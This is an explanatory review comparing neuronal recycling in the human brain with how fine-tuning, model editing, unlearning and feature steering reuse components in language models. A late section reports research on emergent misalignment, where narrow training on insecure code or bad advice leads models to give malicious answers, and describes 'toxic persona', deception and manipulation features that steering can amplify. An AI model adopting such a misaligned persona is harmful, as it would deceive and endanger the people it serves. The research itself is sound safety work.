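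If reading depends on older circuits, their existing tuning should make some parts of it easy and others hard. Some of the useful tuning seems to be present in monkeys. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports that a simple classifier could tell words from non-words using the activity of neurons in monkeys that had never been trained with letters. Telling mirror images apart is one of the hard parts. The visual system tends to treat them as alike, since a cup facing left is the same object as a cup facing right, but a reader has to tell "b" from "d". Readers seem to carry this distinction over to objects. *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read interferes with recognizing that a picture of a familiar object and its mirror image show the same thing.

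Accounts differ on what happens to the region's older function. *The inferior temporal cortex* uses the word "recycling" only when the original function is not entirely lost. *The reading brain*, a review, describes the hypothesis as claiming that reading displaces the region's other functions, and raises the question of where they go, since people keep them after learning to read. Only the second version predicts that the region should respond less to something else in readers.

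### Whether words displace faces

Faces were the obvious candidate, because recognizing them takes the same fine central vision as reading. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 as children. The better people read, the more strongly their word area responded to strings of letters. Reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response, and the effect also appeared among people who had never gone to school.

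The evidence that learning to read reduced responses to faces was much weaker. Face responses in the word area tended to be lower in better readers, but the trend across all 63 people was not significant (p = 0.09). The difference between the ten illiterate adults and 11 readers from similar social and economic backgrounds was significant (p = 0.003). Reading ability made no difference at the spot near the word area where each person's response to faces peaked. Responses were lower only in rings of cortex six or more voxels from that peak. Dehaene and colleagues called the competition between words and faces modest, and concluded that reading limits how far face responses spread without weakening them at their centre.

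A larger study did not find even this loss. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned more than 90 people in northern India, ranging from completely illiterate to highly literate. Literacy did not reduce the extent of responses to faces or other images. It also made the activity patterns for text and faces more alike, although competition between the two might be expected to make them less alike. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, team member Falk Huettig describes the word area as overlaid on its neighbours. *The effect of literacy acquisition on cortical and subcortical networks*, which followed Hindi speakers as they learned to read, likewise found no direct evidence of changes in how they processed faces, tools or houses.

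Readers do not seem to be worse at recognizing objects either. In *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition?*, a study of 97 people from the same socioeconomic background, literacy was associated with better object recognition, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. This is evidence against reading harming object recognition by taking over its cortex, though object recognition could lose some cortex without getting worse if other cortex could do the same job.

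Most of these studies compared adults, but competition may happen earlier. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. According to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, the voxels that came to prefer words had only weak preferences beforehand, in some cases for tools but not for faces. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to propose that word responses develop in weakly committed cortex and then block face responses from expanding into it, which shifts the growth of face responses towards the right hemisphere. Blocking would also explain why the adults' face responses differed only at the edges.

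### Limb responses in growing children

Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, followed older children for longer and found an unexpected loss. They scanned 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, in 128 sessions, following each child for up to five years. The children looked at ten kinds of image, including made-up words, faces, limbs and headless bodies.

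In the outer part of the left ventral temporal cortex, the volume that preferred words roughly doubled, from about 500 cubic millimetres at ages 5 to 9 to about 1,000 at ages 13 to 17. The volume that preferred faces also grew, the volume that preferred limbs halved, and the volume that preferred whole bodies did not measurably change. The tissue that became part of the word region mildly preferred limbs but not faces in young children, and its preference for limbs was gone by their teens. The earlier study of six-year-olds did not include pictures of limbs alone, so it could have missed this change.

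However, a region can lose its preference for a category without responding to that category any less. In the tissue that came to prefer words over limbs, the response to words rose but the response to limbs did not fall significantly, so this tissue may still process limbs about as much as before. The response to limbs did fall in the shrinking limb region next to it, where the response to adult faces rose. Nordt and colleagues also could not tell whether the same neurons had changed their tuning, because each voxel contains so many neurons.

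Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults and again found more limb-selective cortex in the children, on the side of the temporal lobe as well as its underside. The limb regions might shrink because of a change in what people look at, whether or not word recognition requires the space. Eye-tracking studies show that preschool children look more at limbs, whereas literate adults look more at text.

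In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons over two weeks in either letters or spoken language, to separate the effects of reading lessons from everything else that happens as a child grows. Before and after the lessons, they measured the magnetic fields produced by the children's brain activity. The two courses changed the future word area differently, but mainly because its response to words fell in the spoken-language group, which no version of the hypothesis predicts. Among children who learned letters, those whose response to words rose more also tended to show a larger rise for faces (r = 0.48), whereas a trade-off would produce the opposite pattern. But two weeks was not long enough to produce a preference for words, so the experiment cannot rule out competition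 over several years.

These results support the narrower form of the recycling hypothesis. Reading develops in cortex that suits it and was only weakly specialized before. The preference for limbs is the one with the best evidence of being lost.

### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

The first detailed studies of fine-tuning found even less disruption. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had either built the abilities in or trained the models on artificial tasks such as counting symbols. A fine-tuned model could seem to have lost an old ability, but further training on a related task restored it within a few steps, much faster than a model without the ability could learn it. Removing a few components could also restore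 it. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a "wrapper", a small change that redirects an ability without erasing it.

Nikhil Prakash, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The model read which object was in each of several boxes, then completed a sentence such as "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time, while versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although nobody had trained them on boxes.

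The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. Some heads find the position of the box in question, others pass that position along, and the last group fetches the object there. When they kept only these 72 heads working in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, accuracy was 72–73%, higher than that of the whole original model. They then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original. Most of the resulting improvement came from the heads that pass along the position and fetch the object, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened the old circuit.

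This is good evidence that training on one skill can improve a circuit for another. It is weaker evidence about how models learn something new, because Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well. A person who reads faster after practice is a closer parallel than an illiterate person who learns to read.

### New connections between old components

Xu Wang, Yan Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose mathematical tasks on which the model did poorly before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, they compared each circuit's components and edges (the connections through which one component's output affects another) before and after fine-tuning. The components stayed largely the same, but the edges changed considerably. They then divided a limited number of trainable parameters among the layers, giving more to those whose edges changed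 most, and accuracy rose by an average of 2.46% over the standard method.

Anderson expects something similar in brains, where different tasks combine the same regions in different arrangements. But finding the same components is weak evidence of reuse when the components are large. Wang and colleagues counted each layer of neurons as a single component, and Li and Subramani found that such layers tend to belong to every circuit. A layer could have stayed in the circuit even if the neurons inside it had changed completely.

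A crosscoder can compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, so each feature has one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned one. If the direction in the original model has a length near zero, the feature seems to be new. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference often fails. The usual training penalty can shrink that direction to zero even when the original model has the feature, or split one shared feature into two that look separate. With a different penalty, they still found some features that seemed specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, including ones for refusing requests and for noticing false information. Fine-tuning can therefore add features, but comparisons that use the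 usual penalty overcount them.

### What constrains the new use

A new skill has to fit the brain's wiring, which is why the word area appears in nearly the same place in different people. In Dehaene and colleagues' study, even the adults who had learned to read late responded to letters there. A transformer has no equivalent of physical distance, since any component can read what earlier components have written to the residual stream. Its constraints come mostly from what it has already learned.

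In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta fine-tuned a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, but let the weights change only along 200 randomly chosen directions. The model still reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so most of the machinery for the judgement must already have been in place. By contrast, one of Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks, which had never learned to reverse a direction, struggled with a task that required it.

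These constraints are weaker than the brain's. With enough data and large enough changes to its weights, a developer can train a transformer to do something its existing circuits are poorly suited to, though this may damage those circuits.

### Whether the old use survives

That damage is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network trains only on a new one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one.

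Forgetting can happen even when a network could perform both the old and new tasks with the same weights. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task is to output 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, and the weights $(1, 0)$ do this perfectly. The new task is to output 0 for the input $(1, 1)$. Training on the new task alone changes both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and it stops at $(0.5, -0.5)$. The output on the new task is now correct, but the output on the old task has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights $(1, -1)$ would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them.

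James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the old task depends only on $w_1$, so the penalty holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ move to −1.

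The "wrapper" experiments showed that poor performance on the old task does not prove that the old circuit is gone. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, 2023) reports a similar effect in language models. Fine-tuning made the models too likely to treat any prompt as an instance of the new task. Translating a prompt into a language that was rare in the fine-tuning data restored some of the lost ability. The models could still do the old task but no longer identified the prompts that called for it. Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

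How much a model forgets during fine-tuning also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared fine-tuning on written examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained on written examples that had learned the new task equally well. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to move them less.

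People still recognize faces after they learn to read, and one likely reason is that they keep seeing faces every day, much like a network that trains on a mixture of tasks. Limb responses might be the exception if children look at hands less as they grow. But Nordt and colleagues did not test whether the children became worse at recognizing limbs, so the tuning may have changed without any loss of ability.

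### How much changes locally

In Anderson's theory, a circuit can gain a new use by connecting to new partners, with little change inside it. Learning to read seems to change the circuit itself as well. The word area's responses change in strength and preference, even when people look at meaningless letter strings during an unrelated task. Neuronal recycling differs in this respect from the purest form of reuse, in which the circuit works as it did before.

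A new edge appears in a transformer only when one component writes something different or another reads something different, and both depend on weights inside the components. The changed edges that Wang and colleagues report therefore also involve changes inside components, though possibly small ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that fine-tuning changes. Reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's weights, spread across nearly all the layers, while fine-tuning on examples changed far more. Rounding may explain part of the low count, because many models store weights with so few digits that a change of less than about 0.2% leaves the stored value the same. The count is also weak evidence of how much a model's function changed, since one small change can redirect a whole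 circuit and many changes can cancel out.

### What would count as a new circuit

The question arises most clearly for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before answering. This training can greatly improve a model's results in mathematics, perhaps by building new mechanisms or by teaching the model when to use ones it already has.

Constantin Venhoff, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' answers into types, such as checking a result or trying another approach. For each type, they found a vector that made the base model, which had no reasoning training, produce that kind of step. They then let the base model write the answers and added the vectors at moments chosen with the help of the reasoning model. In the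 best case, this closed 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematical problems, although they intervened on only about 12% of tokens and changed no weights.

The result is impressive, but some of what the researchers attribute to the base model might lie in the vectors. The vectors were optimized on reasoning text, and Hewitt's experiments show that a single trained vector can make a model do a lot.

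Behavioural evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts and a trained model on 50%. With 100 attempts, the base model will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, so a tenfold improvement need not mean that the model can solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the reinforcement-trained models they tested did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and it solved some kinds of problem on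 which its base model had failed at every attempt. The results probably depend on the length and variety of training, and these open models received much less of it than the strongest models do now.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Yein Park, Minbyul Jeong and Jaewoo Kang (2025) found attention heads that joined the circuits for reasoning problems only after training. Fine-tuning on examples steadily added such heads, whereas reinforcement learning added and dropped a smaller number during training. The researchers describe these heads as newly specialized, but a head can join a circuit because its old operation has become useful, just as a patch of cortex can join the reading network because it already handled fine shapes.

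Whether a circuit is new therefore depends on what has to be new about it.

| What must be new | In a fine-tuned model | In a person who learns to read |
|---|---|---|
| The parts | Usually impossible, because the architecture stays the same | Very unlikely, because reading uses existing cortex |
| The connections between parts | Yes, in Wang and colleagues' tasks | Plausible, but measures of local activity do not show it |
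| The operation a part performs | Disputed for reasoning training | Unknown |

The last criterion is the most informative, and researchers can test it in networks. They could restore the original weights of a head that joined a circuit during fine-tuning and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the circuit still worked, the head's operation would be old, and training would have changed only what reached it or what happened to its output. If the circuit failed, and no change to the head's input could make the original version produce the right output, the operation would be new. Nobody can restore a reader's cortex to its earlier state, so the closest equivalent would be to record the same neurons in a monkey before and after it learned to recognize letter strings, and test whether a rule fitted to their earlier responses to objects also predicted their later responses to letters.

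## Side effects of intervening on shared components

When several functions depend on one part, changing it to alter one function can disrupt the others until something else takes over the part's work. Changing a part with only one function can also have side effects, because the parts that receive its output may stop working normally when that output suddenly changes. These downstream parts may adjust and recover even if the original part never does.

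### Numbers and fingers in the angular gyrus

The left angular gyrus is a standard example of the first route. Anderson suggested that one storage array there might serve both fingers and numbers. In *Writing, Calculating, and Finger Recognition in the Region of the Angular Gyrus*, Franck-Emmanuel Roux and colleagues (2003) applied current to this region during brain surgery and found one site where it disrupted both calculation and the ability to tell which finger is which.

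Rusconi, Walsh and Butterworth (2005), in *Dexterity with numbers*, found a similar result in healthy adults using magnetic pulses. In two tasks, participants felt a touch on one finger and pressed a key with the same finger or its counterpart on the other hand. In two others, they matched pairs of digits by size or by whether they were odd or even. Pulses over the left angular gyrus disrupted both finger awareness and the processing of number size in these adults, even though they no longer used their fingers for simple arithmetic.

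Damage to the left parietal lobe occasionally causes Gerstmann syndrome, in which a patient has trouble calculating, recognizing fingers, telling left from right, and writing. Josef Gerstmann thought that all four abilities depended on one function. Rusconi, Pinel and colleagues (2009) tested this in *A Disconnection Account of Gerstmann Syndrome* by scanning five people as they used each of the four abilities and analysing each brain separately. They found no significant overlap between all four in anyone's left parietal cortex. However, nerve fibres from the four sets of active areas came together in a small region of white matter beneath the cortex, close to where a patient with the pure syndrome had a lesion. A lesion there could cause all four problems by cutting four separate connections.

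The 2009 study looked for cortex shared by all four abilities, so it does not rule out a smaller region shared by the number and finger abilities. But it shows that two abilities can fail together because their connections pass through the same place. The stimulation results are therefore good evidence that the number and finger abilities depend on neighbouring or shared tissue, but much weaker evidence that they depend on the same operation.

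### Sudden silencing and recovery

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed the second route in rats and zebra finches. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing the relevant part of the motor cortex. But five rats performed far worse when the researchers temporarily silenced a much smaller area with the drug muscimol. In one rat that received both treatments, the drug disrupted performance, but a permanent lesion had no effect when the researchers tested the rat ten days later. Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in another five rats.

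In the finches, the researchers targeted Nif, an area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with lesions of Nif on both sides began singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. Another five received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

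To see what happened in the first hours after a lesion, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, activity in HVC fell sharply and some songs were badly degraded. The song returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern during singing did so by the third.

Otchy and colleagues think that the neurons in HVC adjusted to the loss of input. For example, a neuron that fires when its total input exceeds 10 might normally receive 6 from within HVC and 5 from Nif. Without Nif, it receives only 6 and stays silent. If its threshold then drops to 5, it fires again, although nothing has replaced Nif. A computer model with this kind of adjustment reproduced the recovery, including an initial period in which songs slowed down and often stopped early.

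The researchers call an area permissive if a behaviour requires its activity but not any information or computation from it, and instructive if it supplies something essential that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a learned song, but it may be instructive for other things, such as helping a young bird learn its song by imitation.

Neurologists call remote effects of this kind "diaschisis". Constantin von Monakow coined the term in 1914 for a temporary loss of function in intact areas that a lesion has cut off from their usual input. In *Diaschisis*, Carrera and Tononi (2014) define it more broadly as changes in distant brain activity that result directly from a local injury, correlate with behaviour and tend to return to normal over time.

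The evidence that diaschisis causes symptoms is uneven. One patient with a stroke in the left thalamus had severe memory loss and reduced metabolism in a distant part of the cortex. Damage to one side of the cortex often reduces metabolism in the opposite side of the cerebellum, but researchers have not found clear symptoms resulting from it. Changes in the connections between distant areas seem to match patients' symptoms more consistently than changes in the activity of a single area.

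### Recovery with a substitute

An animal's recovery after a lesion does not prove that the lost area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over. To distinguish between these possibilities, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex. They silenced it first on a third of trials, then throughout whole sessions for six days, and finally on a third of trials again.

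| Silencing | Prediction if the area is permissive | Prediction if it is instructive but has a substitute | Result in 13 mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On some trials | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Throughout each session | Recovers as other areas adjust | Recovers as the substitute takes over | Recovered by the first full day |
| On some trials again | Little or no impairment | Impaired, because the mouse relies on the area again | Impaired |

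The last result suggests that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task but can switch to something else. They did not do badly at the start of every session, as would be expected if downstream areas had adjusted during each silenced session and returned to their old state overnight. However, continuous light reduced activity in the visual cortex by only about 76%, so the mice could have learned to use the remaining activity there instead of switching to something else.

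### Removing parts of a language model

Ablating neurons in a language model can also harm tasks other than the target. In Han and colleagues' experiments, this harm was mainly to tasks in the same domain as the target. We would expect this if related tasks share components, but the averages do not show whether the neurons served the same function in each task.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which much of the damage seems to come from the second route. Setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero left the model unable to produce sensible text, whereas removing 7,000 other unusually large weights had little effect. The single weight normally creates a very large activation, which later layers carry forward. Restoring that activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Concluding that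 this weight stores the model's knowledge or grammar would be a mistake, like concluding that Nif stores a finch's song.

Unlike HVC, a transformer does not adjust itself after the loss, so any recovery beyond self-repair requires training.

### Editing one fact

Developers sometimes want to change a single fact, such as a company's chief executive, without retraining the whole model. Some editing methods treat a layer as a store that turns an input vector $k$, standing for a subject, into an output $Wk$, which carries information about it. To make the subject $k_*$ produce a new output $v_*$, the simplest edit is

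$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\mathsf T}}{k_*\cdot k_*}.$$

For any other subject $k$, the output then changes by

$$(W'-W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*\cdot k}{k_*\cdot k_*}.$$

If the target subject's vector $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$ and another subject's vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the second subject receives 60% of the intended change. Only subjects whose vectors are at right angles to $k_*$ are unaffected. ROME, the best-known method of this type, reduces the problem by accounting for which input directions are common in ordinary text.

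Side effects still occur. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) used ROME, a model-editing method, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a version of GPT-2. When a sentence about the Louvre came before a question about Barack Obama, the edited model associated him with Rome too. Standard tests had missed this because their questions about other subjects didn't mention the edited one.

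Some changes outside the edited fact are correct. If an edit moves a footballer to a club in another country, the model should also change its answer about which league the player competes in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing methods produce such changes and found that they often fail to. An edit can therefore miss changes that should follow from it while also altering unrelated facts.

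Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. When they made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. To protect other facts, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for a large sample of other inputs almost unchanged. This directly addresses the overlap in the formula, but it can protect only facts whose input vectors resemble those in the sample.

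### Unlearning a body of knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove a large body of information, such as the text of a book, without changing the rest of the model. In *MUSE* (2024), Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most stopped the model from reciting the text, but they often damaged its general abilities, and the damage grew with successive unlearning requests.

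Locating the right components first can reduce side effects, but patching does not always find them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers where patching located a fact were often not the best ones to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) located the components that look up facts about a subject, as opposed to those that merely affect the answer. Restricting unlearning to these components reduced side effects and made the information harder to relearn. The two results are compatible because patching can identify a component that affects the answer without showing what that component does.

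Intervening on features does not guarantee fewer side effects either. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to suppress knowledge of certain biology questions. Setting the features to zero did not work, so they had to make them negative. When they did this to many features at once, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method.

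### Steering along a feature

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to a model's activations. If the direction $d$ has length 1 and the model reads another feature along $u$, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes that reading by $\alpha(d\cdot u)$. When the overlap $d\cdot u$ is 0.1, a strength of 2 changes the reading by 0.2, and a strength of 20 changes it by 2. If changes smaller than 1 have no effect on the model's output, the side effect will appear only with strong steering.

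In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering changed some bias scores without much loss of general ability, while stronger steering made the model less capable. Steering a feature that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the score for age bias.

A description of what activates a feature is a poor guide to what steering it will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, compares two features that both respond to "green" and related contexts. When a researcher asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature mostly feeds into features for writing colours as computer codes, and suppressing the second feature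 made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
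|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| The same text and the features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Predictions based only on what activated the features were barely better than guessing. Knowing the features' downstream connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. There were only ten groups, each with only one intended effect. Predicting every side effect of a feature should be harder, because its influence depends on the prompt.

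### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of its training data. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

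One explanation is that the training strengthens a feature for a kind of character, or persona, that the model uses in many contexts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by comparing GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice in several fields. From 2.1 million autoencoder features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. The researchers limited incoherent answers to 10% in both cases.

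Models that had never received safety training also became broadly misaligned, so damage to that training cannot fully explain the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended the steering results to four open models. Steering a single feature could raise the misalignment rate to as much as 62%, or bring a misaligned model's rate close to its original level. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity, which suggests that several shared features are involved.

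Different narrow datasets also seem to affect the same part of activation space. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different datasets moved in nearly the same direction. The same group later argued that broad misalignment is an easier solution for training to find than misbehavior in just one field.

### Whether the shared feature causes the effect

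Steering shows that a feature can produce misalignment, but fine-tuning might produce it in another way. Nadaf therefore removed a set of persona directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Nadaf had found these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, by telling the model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, having it read identical responses in both cases, and recording how its activations differed.

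Removing these directions during training reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers at rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained to give, and so had nothing to generalize. Giving reckless advice in one field may simply be part of the same persona, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' contrast between insecure and educational code. In free answers, Nadaf's models trained on educational code were misaligned at least as often as those trained on insecure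 code.

The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about 36%. The persona directions may be important while the behaviour forms, with other directions helping to express it later. Alternatively, the later intervention may have been weaker.

Nadaf found that preventing fine-tuning from changing a related set of weight directions slightly lowered a measure of broad misalignment. It also reduced the model's score for portraying a competent villain on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while an equally large random constraint left the score at 9.56. A model may need some of the same components to write a convincing villain as to behave like one.

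A shared persona probably explains much of emergent misalignment, but it does not predict everything. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied considerably between questions, and that the model's activations before the narrow training could help predict which answers would become misaligned. The training data also matter, since Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause the effect with harmful documents written by people, but did cause it with question-and-answer pairs based on those documents. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection from Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress it in a model trained on insecure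 code.

### Testing for side effects

A test limited to the target task cannot reveal side effects, and adding a few questions may not be enough. Betley and colleagues' rates of 20% and 6% came from the same kind of model and differed because of the questions. It helps to test the model on tasks that use the same component, tasks that resemble the target but use other components, and tasks that have little in common with either. Researchers should also decide beforehand which changes would be legitimate consequences, such as the footballer's new league.

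A control intervention should match the real one in more than size. Otchy and colleagues injected the same drug near Nif, and Quintana and colleagues compared lesions of the visual cortex with lesions of an area for touch. In neural networks, the usual control is a random direction, which can be too weak a comparison. Nadaf measured how closely the first step of various kinds of training aligned with a shift towards misaligned answers. The alignment was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, but only 0.000003 for a random direction. With only the random direction as a control, the alignment for insecure code would have looked unusually high, even though it was higher for harmless chat.

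Testing several doses is more informative than testing one. If the target behaviour changes at a low dose and other abilities fail only at a high one, the doses in between are useful. If both change together at every dose, the intervention probably cannot separate them. High doses can also make a measured rate misleading. In Nadaf's experiment, measured misalignment eventually fell as steering became stronger, because too many answers had become too incoherent to be counted.

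Whether a deficit fades with time helps to distinguish the two routes, though recovery can have several causes. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion and silencing techniques, gives the example of two brain structures that can each trigger eye movements. Losing either one causes a temporary problem, while losing both causes a lasting one. Recovery can also be very fast. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement, in which activity in one hemisphere recovered soon after experimenters briefly silenced it, but not when they silenced both hemispheres. The intact hemisphere had apparently restored activity in the silenced one.

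Further training gives a damaged network a chance to recover, as time does for an injured brain. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez (2024) removed the neurons most associated with a concept and retrained the model. It quickly regained the concept, partly by using neurons that already represented something similar, some of which then represented both their original concept and the relearned one. Retraining can therefore repair the damage while causing concepts to share neurons they didn't share before.

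Otchy and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to reduce this problem. Their rats recovered without practising the lever task, so relearning was an unlikely explanation. A researcher could similarly retrain an ablated network on text that excludes the affected tasks. If performance on those tasks recovered anyway, the ablation had probably disturbed later layers that needed only to adjust. If performance recovered only after training on the tasks themselves, the network had more likely lost something and learned to replace it.

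## Where the comparison between cortex and transformers fails

Otchy and colleagues' recovery test would be useful for language models even if transformers were not organized like brains at all. Using brain evidence to predict how a transformer shares its components is riskier, because the prediction holds only if whatever causes sharing in the brain also operates in the transformer. Cortex and transformers differ in at least six ways that matter for such predictions.

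### What neuroscience can offer

Researchers already use some of neuroscience's methods to study neural networks. To find out what a layer represents, they often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the layer's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that neuroscientists use essentially the same method to decode patterns across voxels.

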